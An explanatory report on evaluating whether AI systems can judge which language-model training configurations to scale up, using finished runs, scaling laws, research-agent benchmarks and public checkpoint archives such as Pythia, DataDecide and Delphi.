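# Testing whether AI systems can judge which training configurations to scale up, using runs that have already finished

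## Scaling decisions and how finished runs can test them

A scaling decision is the choice of which configuration to train at a much larger compute budget, based on runs at smaller budgets. A configuration is the full set of choices that defines a training run: data, architecture, optimizer, learning rate, model size and amount of training text. Developers of large language models face this choice before every major run. They can try many configurations in small models but very few in large ones, and results from small models do not always hold for large ones. So far people have made most of these decisions. AI systems now do much of the other work in AI research, so it is useful to know whether they could make this choice too. One way to find out that takes little compute is to test them on large runs that have already finished.

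### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

A language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining, which adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Developers track progress with validation loss. They run the model on text kept out of training and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.2 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 25, and at 2.5 nats the probability is about one in 12.

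Researchers measure a run's training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual approximation is 6ND, so doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute.

Buyers choose a model for what it can do, such as answering questions or writing code, not for its loss. Developers measure these abilities with downstream benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a score such as the percentage correct. Loss and benchmark scores usually move together. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. When the data differ, equal loss no longer implies equal abilities. A developer can therefore compare two architectures by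 loss alone but needs benchmarks as well to compare two datasets.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to cheap runs, that predicts the loss of an expensive one. The most common form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of D tokens. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to finished runs. α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow.

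Hoffmann and colleagues used fits of this kind, along with two other methods, to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and training tokens. An earlier scaling law had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Their own runs, numbering more than 400, suggested increasing both in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as the existing Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks. Because Gopher already existed, they could compare both options at full size, which is rare for a scaling decision.

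### An invented scaling decision

Suppose a developer has two data recipes, one of heavily filtered educational text and one of broader web text, and can train only one model of 9.6 billion parameters. The developer trains a 150-million-parameter model on each recipe, with 20 tokens per parameter, and compares their losses on the same validation text. A real developer would also run benchmarks, for the reason above. The table gives those two losses and the ones the developer would get from runs it has not done. All the losses are made up and follow 2.30 + 0.90/s^(1/3) for the filtered recipe and 2.26 + 0.98/s^(1/3) for the broad one, where s is the model's size as a multiple of 150 million.

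| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss, filtered | Loss, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3 billion | 2.7 × 10^18 | 3.200 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 1.1 × 10^19 | 3.014 | 3.038 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10^19 | 2.867 | 2.877 |
| 1.2 billion | 24 billion | 1.7 × 10^20 | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| 9.6 billion | 192 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 2.525 | 2.505 |

The 150-million-parameter models are proxy runs, small runs that stand in for a larger one. The target scale, the model size for which the recipe is being chosen, is 9.6 billion parameters. The filtered recipe does better in the proxy runs but worse at the target scale, because its curve starts lower but levels off at a higher floor. This change in order is called a rank reversal, and it happens where the two recipes' curves cross, at 1.2 billion parameters.

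A developer who trusts the proxy runs gives the slot to the filtered recipe and gets a loss of 2.525, which doesn't look wrong. To discover the mistake, the developer would also have to train the rejected recipe at 9.6 billion parameters. This is a counterfactual run, meaning a run of an option that a developer would normally have turned down, and it would take as much compute as 4,096 of the small runs. It would show that the developer's regret, the gap between the chosen configuration and the best one available, is 0.020 nat.

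Curves also cross in real training runs, sometimes over a much smaller increase in scale. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models of 35 million parameters reached a lower loss with 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nat.

Small runs can also mislead when the underlying curves never cross. One cause is chance. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) gathered data on 485 published models and reported that the loss can vary by up to 4% between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The filtered recipe leads by 1.25% at 150 million parameters, so a developer with one run of each recipe could not be sure that the lead was real. Another cause is poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues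 sampled settings such as the learning rate at random and found that 7.9% landed within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A good configuration can easily lose at small scale because nobody found the right settings for it. When the team tried only 4 settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

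Extrapolating a fitted curve does not always settle which configuration to scale up. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of placing the normalization layers in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. They fitted their scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm, which normalizes before each sublayer, did better over the whole tested range. Beyond that range, the prediction depended on what they assumed about the floor E. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because they trust a fitted law most near its data. The choice required judgment beyond the fitted formula, and we would like to test that kind of judgment in AI systems.

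### What a finished run makes possible

Testing an AI system's scaling decisions live is expensive. To get one data point, an evaluator would have to let the system pick a configuration, pay for the large run, and then pay for a second large run with the configuration it rejected to see whether the pick was right.

If both large runs already exist, the evaluator can show the system only the small-scale results, ask which configuration to scale up, and check its choice against the recorded outcome. This is a retrospective prediction task. The large runs don't have to be repeated, so each further test uses only the compute needed to run the system being tested. The evaluator can give the same decision to ten different systems, or to one system with more or less evidence. With enough decisions, the evaluator can tell skill from luck.

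Finished runs are a fair test only if the system hasn't already learned the answer, for example from its training data (evaluators call this leakage), and if the archive includes the configurations that lost. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of models trained to supply such losers, points out that earlier work had checked its prediction methods without observing how the alternatives would have turned out. A company's record of its own flagship models would have the same gap, since it contains mostly the configurations the company chose.

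An evaluator can put three types of question to such an archive, and they test different things.

The simplest test is to rank the candidates. The system sees the proxy runs for two recipes and predicts which will perform better at 9.6 billion parameters. Its decision accuracy is the share of predictions it gets right over many pairs. This test is closest to what a developer needs, but a single correct answer is little evidence of skill, because random guessing would be right half the time.

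A forecasting question requires a number, such as the loss the broad recipe will reach. This is more demanding and allows partial credit, but more accurate forecasts can lead to worse decisions. Suppose one system predicts a loss of 2.60 for the filtered recipe and 2.58 for the broad one. Both predictions are off by 0.075, but they imply the correct choice. A second system, which predicts 2.510 and 2.515, picks the wrong recipe even though its errors are at least five times smaller.

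The third type concerns which small experiments to run before deciding. Suppose the developer has enough compute for another 40 runs at 150 million parameters, about 1% of what the large run would use. The developer could repeat each recipe 20 more times at that size. This would leave little doubt that the filtered recipe leads there, and so make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With the same compute, the developer could instead train each recipe once at 300 million parameters and once at 600 million. The lead would shrink from 0.040 at 150 million to 0.024 at 300 million and 0.010 at 600 million, which would strongly suggest that the curves are about to cross, assuming chance variation is not large enough to hide the trend. In a retrospective version, the evaluator looks up and reveals the recorded result of whichever experiment the system chooses, so no new training is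 needed. This procedure is known as replay.

Some evidence suggests that this last skill is separate from the ability to come up with methods. *MLS-Bench* (2026) had five agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) divide a limited compute budget across experiments and model sizes. GPT-5.4 was the only one to improve its result, and it used little of its budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of compute, but its result got worse. One experiment with five agents is limited evidence, and newer models have since replaced both of these.

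### Why anyone wants the measurement

The main reason to test whether AI systems can judge which training configurations to scale up is that forecasts of AI progress increasingly depend on this ability. AI systems have become good at writing code and running experiments, but compute is still limited. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Research Preference Models* that an agent can propose far more candidate programs than it has the compute to run, so progress depends mainly on the choice of which ones to run. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, but that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

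Scaling decisions affect a lot of spending, most of it outside the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A final run is still the largest single investment, but a system that chose small experiments badly could waste more in total than one that picked the wrong final configuration.

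Researchers call the broader skill research taste. It covers choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and interpreting the results, but not implementing the experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, treats taste as an input separate from coding. In that model, once a project runs short of compute for experiments, further gains in coding matter less and less, and taste determines how much each experiment yields. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define the experimental part of taste as a multiplier on compute, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half the serial compute has twice the expert's taste. When they put their own estimate of how fast AI taste is growing into the forecast, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of a self-sustaining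 acceleration driven by taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend continues and that skill on their tasks carries over to frontier research. Still, few other inputs could move such a forecast by a year and a half, and the estimate for taste rests on very little data.

How much developers already delegate these decisions to AI systems is a separate question from how well the systems would make them. The evaluation group METR assessed the use of agents inside four frontier labs in February and March 2026. According to Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, a study of how agents choose experiments, METR found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. OpenAI likewise wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems",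 and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output.

That may be changing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said on the lab's podcast that agents there now control part of its compute and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported his comments in late November. The lab has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or which experiments it is used for.

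## Why research benchmarks rarely test this judgment

Benchmarks for AI research agents mostly measure how good a result an agent can produce with the compute it has. A scaling decision concerns a run that the agent can't do, so these benchmarks can't score the decision. A few recent tests come closer to testing this judgment. Several others replace the run's outcome with something easier to collect, such as expert opinion or citations.

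### What the main benchmarks score

Most well-known benchmarks give an agent a problem, a computer and a deadline. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora et al., 2024) gives agents starter code for machine learning problems to improve. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model, and checks whether an agent's entry would have won a medal. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan et al., 2025) adds problems in reinforcement learning and game theory. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), agents have to reproduce the results of a conference paper without seeing the original code. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) keeps the data and baselines of five conference papers, removes each paper's proposed method, and has agents come up with their own.

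RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) consists of seven research engineering problems that human experts also attempted. Singularity-Bench (2026) covers six tasks in building an AI system, including pretraining, and compares each agent's work with a human-built reference.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Compute per attempt | Score | Check at a larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MLAgentBench* | 13 | At least 48 GB of GPU memory, 5 hours | Whether the agent beats the starter code's result by more than 10% | No |
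| *MLE-bench* | 75 | One A10 GPU (24 GB), up to 24 hours | Medals, by the thresholds for human competitors | No |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 640 GB of GPU memory, 8 to 32 hours | Each task's own metric, compared with human experts | In one task, at 50 times the compute |
| *MLGym* | 13 | 640 GB of GPU memory, 30 minutes | Improvement over a baseline | No |
| *PaperBench* | 20 | One A10 GPU, up to 12 hours | Weighted share of a rubric that the replication satisfies | No |
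| *ResearchGym* | 5 | One GPU, up to 24 hours | The source paper's metric, relative to its authors' result | No |
| *Singularity-Bench* | 6 | Same hardware as the human-built reference | Result relative to that reference | No |

The compute figures for MLAgentBench, RE-Bench and MLGym come from a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues.

These budgets are roughly enough for one proxy run. An A10 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 15 hours for the 150-million-parameter run, the smallest in the invented example above, and about seven years for the 9.6-billion-parameter run.

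The exception in RE-Bench is the Scaling Law Experiment task. The agent may train models with up to 10^16 FLOPs each, then must use the results to choose the model width and number of training steps that will give the lowest loss at 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, without testing its answer first. This is real extrapolation, but narrower than most scaling decisions. The agent decides how to split a budget within one design, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Chinchilla, and never has to choose between two designs or two datasets. The target run is also tiny, with less than a fifth of the compute of the smallest run in the invented example. One H100, a much faster GPU than the A10, could finish it in about 20 minutes, so the agent is limited by the task's rules rather than by a shortage of hardware. Because this is only one task, its results can't show whether an agent chose well through skill or luck.

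Newer benchmarks have mostly kept to the older pattern. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a longer list of evaluations and found that most either score agents on a narrow metric or have people review the papers that agents write. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 come closer to testing scaling decisions. In *SLDBench v2* (2026), agents spend a budget on small experiments from real training records, fit a scaling law and are scored on hidden larger runs, but the score measures the law's accuracy rather than the choice between rival configurations. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has models forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%, so it tests predictions about the same run rather than a larger one. Neither benchmark directly tests the developer's question of which configuration will win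 at the target scale.

### Where the gap comes from

Benchmarks could test this judgment with little compute by asking about finished runs. Without finished runs, compute is the obvious obstacle, since marking a single scaling decision among ten recipes at 9.6 billion parameters would take ten runs and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) gave two models 18,438 pairs of machine learning solutions and asked which solution in each pair would score higher, without letting the models run either one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always picks the more complex solution. An evaluator with access to finished large runs could write scaling questions in the same way.

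A benchmark for this judgment needs losing full-size runs as well as winning ones, but the losing runs usually don't exist. Kaggle has many losing entries because an entry costs little to make. A losing pretraining recipe gets trained at full size only if somebody does it on purpose, as Magnusson and colleagues did for DataDecide. Writing better questions can't solve this problem, because the cost of training limits which runs are available to ask about.

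Secrecy is another reason these tests are rare, but probably a lesser one. Developers of the largest models publish few of their training records, so outsiders can't build questions from runs near the frontier, and public tests stop at modest scales. Outsiders can still use smaller runs, and Zhao and colleagues found enough public logs for a test based on 682 real runs. A developer could also test an AI system on its own archive without publishing any of it.

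Some of the gap is deliberate, because benchmark builders want other researchers to be able to run their benchmarks. Garikaparthi and colleagues list heavy compute, such as eight H100s, among the faults of earlier work. They started from 1,387 conference papers and kept only empirical papers that had public code or data and experiments that could run on a CPU or on a GPU with at most 24 GB of memory. That left 90, from which they chose five by hand. The filter makes sense for a benchmark that university groups will use, but it excludes any paper about large pretraining runs and so removes the problems in which scale matters.

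Small tasks also give fast feedback, so an agent can try options whose results a developer would have to predict. *MLGym* gives agents a command that returns their current score on the test set, and they can use it as often as they like. Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench also provides a scoring function on most of its tasks. Chan and colleagues withheld the score during attempts at MLE-bench, but making repeated attempts still improved results. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

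Extra hardware made almost no difference to GPT-4o's results on MLE-bench. The model won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the margins of error overlap. If extra compute barely changes an agent's score, the score is weak evidence of how well the agent allocates compute. The small difference may partly reflect the limits of a 2024 model, since Chan and colleagues read several of the two-GPU logs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

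Judgment still matters when feedback is fast. The GPT-5 agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested stopped improving after about nine hours, and its recurring faults included overconfidence in weak hypotheses and poor time management. An agent with better judgment would have wasted fewer attempts. But the tested agent could always check whether an idea worked before committing to it, which a developer choosing what to scale up can't do.

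The last cause is that end-to-end scores depend not only on judgment but also on coding skill and the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and lets it use tools. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of competitions, depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first beat o1 by 21.0% to 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues changed the prompts and stopped agents from finishing early, o1 won by 24.4% to 16.1%. The models were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal is not evidence of which had better judgment.

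All of these models are old. This problem should shrink as coding agents make fewer engineering mistakes and more of the variation in their scores comes from their choices, but it has not gone away. In one task of *Singularity-Bench*, agents choose the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. Five of them did worse than a naive uniform mixture of the available data, but those five also trained on the fewest tokens, between 0.23 and 2.0 billion, while the others used 5.9 to 13.2 billion. The score alone can't show whether they chose the wrong data or trained on too little of it.

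An evaluator can separate this judgment from other skills by asking only for a prediction, and can prevent trial and error by hiding the large-scale results. Neither step costs much, but obtaining the missing results for configurations that performed poorly is expensive.

### Tests that do without outcomes

Some groups test research judgment without using outcomes. In the most careful attempt, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another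 researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 10 percentage points either way, so even that result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

A test like this can't give a model credit for being right when the experts are wrong. If researchers all believed that heavily filtered data beats broad web text at every scale, a model that correctly predicted a rank reversal would lose points. To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues also had to drop the comparisons that the researchers disagreed about. There must have been many of these, since estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and they may include the decisions where better judgment would help most.

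Citations at least record something that happened after the research was done. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used them to train a model that judges which research ideas will have more impact, and its accuracy carried over to later papers and to fields it had not trained on. Citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, gives a similar signal sooner. The model kept its advantage when the papers it compared were similar in authors, institutions, date and topic, which partly answers the worry that such a model learns to recognize famous authors and fashionable topics. But citations measure attention, and a useful dataset that is easy to download may collect more of them than a better training method that is hard to implement. Failed configurations rarely become papers at all, so they are mostly missing from citation data too.

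Other substitutes are further from outcomes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' choices of research ideas with the problems and ideas in papers released in 2026. It counts a weak paper the same as a strong one, because both show a direction that a researcher chose to pursue. It therefore measures whether a model's choices resemble those of human researchers, and a model could match them perfectly while repeating all their mistakes.

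*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize methodologically sound proposals and explicitly leaves out the proposals' eventual impact. But a sound experiment can still lead to a bad decision, as the 20 repeat runs of each recipe would in the invented example.

In *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven machine learning research competitions, language models' ratings of how innovative an agent's solution was did not match how well the solution performed. Seven competitions is a small sample, but the result is a reason to check any substitute for outcomes against recorded outcomes before relying on it.

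### Separate tests and end-to-end tests

In a 2026 position paper, Huang argues for measuring research judgment separately from implementation. Jaffe and Sherburn, who take their definition of research taste from Huang, do this by having the model under test design experiments that a fixed coding agent carries out. Separation is useful in practice because a combined score can rise when the coding improves, which would mislead a forecaster who needs an estimate of taste. Testing judgment separately is also cheap enough that an evaluator can ask a model about thousands of pairs, whereas Garikaparthi and colleagues note that end-to-end research benchmarks typically have two to seven tasks. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt at a single paper cost $400 in model use, plus $66 for grading.

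Garikaparthi and colleagues object that most evaluations cover only fragments of research, such as proposing hypotheses or reproducing a paper. In research, each result changes what to try next, and skill at the separate parts doesn't guarantee skill at the whole. Their results fit this. The GPT-5 agent improved on the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, yet in one run it beat the published solution from a 2025 conference paper. A quiz on research ideas might have shown that the agent could do this, but it wouldn't have shown how rarely the agent succeeds.

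Some weaknesses of AI agents show up only in long attempts. According to Nathani and colleagues' summary of the RE-Bench results, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32. On PaperBench, o1 led the human participants at first, did most of its useful work in the first hour, and fell behind after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues observed that models could write good multi-step plans but failed to carry them out, so a test of planning alone would have overestimated their ability.

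The clearest evidence that judgment and engineering are separate skills comes from two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. In each study, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of credit for model use and further credit for GPUs. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. But when the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers, they rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the agents' choice of data and experiments, and said the papers drew conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

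Judging by the logs, the agents also seem to have used their resources badly. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

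These studies are informative because the same agents, in the same runs, succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Newer models may do better. Jaffe and Sherburn found that one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute more efficiently than their human experts, though on problems chosen to give quick feedback.

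The case studies also lend some support to end-to-end testing. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including subagents they had started themselves. These reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So AI systems could recognize bad research when prompted to look for it, but the agents did not act on the criticism. A retrospective prediction task measures only the first ability, because it prompts the system directly. A developer who plans to let an agent allocate compute for weeks at a time would also need evidence about whether it acts on criticism.

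## Choosing an archive of finished runs

Several research groups have published checkpoint suites, which are families of models trained under controlled conditions and released with logs and intermediate saved states (checkpoints). Most groups built their suites to study something else, such as how models change during training, and few suites include the competing configurations needed to test judgments about which to scale up. The suites with the most competing configurations tend to stop at small target scales.

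### What the archive has to contain

An archive must contain at least two configurations that were each trained at both a small scale and the target scale. Each pair of these configurations makes one possible question, so two configurations give one question, three give three, and 25 give 300.

Each configuration also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. Repeats at small scale show how much of a lead could be due to chance, and repeats at the target scale make errors in the answer key less likely. In the invented example, the broad recipe wins at 9.6 billion parameters by only 0.8%, well within the variation between seeds that Choshen and colleagues reported, so an evaluator with only one large run of each recipe could easily record the wrong winner.

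Full logs let the evaluator use evidence from the middle of a run and catch mistakes in the archive. Pythia, an early suite, has two versions of its 6.9-billion-parameter model because its developers corrected inconsistencies in their code. Choshen and colleagues report that the two differ in loss by 40%. A question that mixed them would mostly test whether the system could guess which one came from the uncorrected code.

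Deciding which experiments are worth running also requires a record of the GPU hours each run took, and estimates from the 6ND formula are a poor substitute. The formula puts the total for all 1,050 DataDecide models below 10^23 FLOPs, which would take under 70,000 GPU hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000. Very small models use large GPUs inefficiently, and some of the time may have gone to runs that aren't in the suite, but we can't tell from a single total how much each contributed.

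Which configuration is best can depend on whether training is measured in FLOPs or in hours. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, compared models with many layers to models with fewer, wider ones. The deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs, but they took significantly more hours to train with common open-source software.

### Archives that mainly vary size

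Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model was trained on the same data in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints. An evaluator can show a system the smaller models and ask it how the largest one turned out.

Pythia offers only two recipes to choose between. Each of its eight models was trained once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. That gives a single pair to compare at the target scale, and it is unclear which recipe is better. Biderman and colleagues saw no clear benefit from removing duplicates, whereas Choshen and colleagues say it lowered the loss by roughly 5%.

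Pythia's small models also make odd proxy runs. Because every size got the same number of tokens, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest model on 25. A developer would have stopped the small run far earlier. Its early checkpoints only partly substitute for a shorter run, because Pythia's learning rate falls gradually over the full run. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through hasn't had the low-rate phase that would end a run planned to be that short.

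*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the originals. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss during training. These two were also the only outliers in final accuracy, and the release includes both. The suite has no competing training recipes to compare, but an evaluator can use it to estimate how large a lead must be to exceed the variation between seeds, or to test whether an AI system can predict which runs will become unstable.

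The Allen Institute for AI also released checkpoints for its OLMo models. Choshen and colleagues used checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's performance with less than 1% error. OLMo is useful for forecasts of this kind, but it includes few models of the same size to choose between.

Delphi extends to larger compute budgets than any of these controlled suites. It comes from Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments and logs, and it follows one recipe from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the project trained several seeds at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs, and its published data include a link to the log for every point it plotted.

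At the smaller budgets, Delphi contains IsoFLOP sweeps, groups of runs that all use the same compute but divide it differently between model size and tokens. An evaluator can use these to ask how best to split a small budget. The model on that card, which used one of the worse splits, has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. From 10^21 FLOPs upward, Marin trained only the split that it expected to be best, so an evaluator can use the large runs to test forecasts but not choices between splits. A follow-up, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, covers midtraining runs with several data mixes and learning rates, and tests predictions on runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. The midtraining runs could support some ranking questions.

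### Archives that vary data or design

DataDecide is the best public source of questions about data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text collections with three seeds, and released more than 30,000 checkpoints. Earlier suites compared at most six collections, though some used slightly more compute per run. Every DataDecide model is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the small runs are sensible proxies for the large ones. Replay works well because the archive has runs for every combination of these collections and sizes, so a system can request any of them.

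Each recipe has three complete runs at 1 billion parameters, and the average of the three determines the winner. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds at this size was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy on most benchmarks. At smaller sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs if they reached a quarter of the compute of a full 1-billion-parameter run, so an evaluator should check that a repeat is complete before treating it as a final result.

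The 300 pairs also contain less information than 300 unrelated comparisons would. Fifteen of the 25 recipes are versions or mixtures of two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline. A system could get many of the pairs right just by knowing that DCLM-Baseline is the better collection. Close variants are realistic, though, because a developer is more likely to be deciding how strictly to filter a dataset than choosing between two unrelated ones.

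*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports IsoFLOP sweeps trained with Marin's software on three datasets: openly licensed text, filtered web text, and web text combined with synthetic rewrites. Each dataset has 85 models across seven budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, and the logs are public. Marin lists 88 models in one of the three download collections, so the counts are worth reconciling first. Three datasets give only three pairs to rank, but an evaluator can use the same runs to ask both which dataset to choose and how to split compute between model size and training tokens.

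The testbed from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, also varies the length of training. They trained four small models on three web datasets at up to eight ratios of tokens to parameters, from 5 to 640, then added models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, for 104 models in all. Developers often train a small model for much longer than Chinchilla's ratio suggests because a small model is cheaper to run afterward, and this testbed can be used to check whether an AI system predicts the effect of the longer training. At the two largest sizes, only the runs at 20 tokens per parameter match across datasets, so only those runs should be used to rank the datasets. Gadre and colleagues also measure loss by default on text from one of the three datasets, which probably favors models trained on it, so benchmark scores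 are a safer outcome for ranking datasets.

The archive from McLeish and colleagues suits questions about design. It has 22 models of different widths and depths, with between 50 million and 2 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens of the same data. An evaluator could show a system how several shapes performed at 50 million parameters and ask whether a standard, wide or deep model performs best at 2 billion. McLeish and colleagues also trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate, which gives pairs that differ only in learning rate. The archive also avoids Pythia's problem with unfinished checkpoints, because they kept the learning rate constant, then took copies of the early checkpoints and lowered the rate to zero over a further 10% of the tokens. The copies behave like complete short runs of 11 to 110 billion tokens.

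The 485 models that Choshen and colleagues gathered belong to more than 40 families, and some of the losses come from published figures. The collection includes designs that the controlled suites lack, such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. But models from different families differ in data, architecture and training settings all at once, so comparing families can't show which choice made one better. The collection is therefore suited to forecasts within one family.

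### How far the archives are from the frontier

According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs each. That figure includes training done after pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs.

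The last column of the table divides 10^26 FLOPs by the compute of each archive's largest run. Using Grok 4's compute instead would make the gaps five times larger. The compute figures for the two Marin archives are their stated budgets, and the others are estimates from 6ND.

| Archive | What varies | Largest run (FLOPs) | Largest run ÷ smallest | Seeds | Questions supported | Frontier run ÷ largest run |
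|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size; duplicates kept or removed | 2.2 × 10^22 | 170 | 1 | Forecasting, one ranking pair | 4,600 |
| PolyPythias | Size, seed | 7.4 × 10^20 | 29 | 10 | Forecasting, spotting unstable runs | 140,000 |
| DataDecide | Data, size | 7.1 × 10^20 | 80,000 | 3 | Ranking, forecasting, choosing experiments | 140,000 |
| Marin IsoFLOP | Data, size, tokens | 10^20 | 100 | 1 | Ranking, forecasting, choosing experiments | 1,000,000 |
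| Delphi | Size, tokens | 10^23 | 33,000 | Several, from 10^21 up | Forecasting, choosing experiments | 1,000 |
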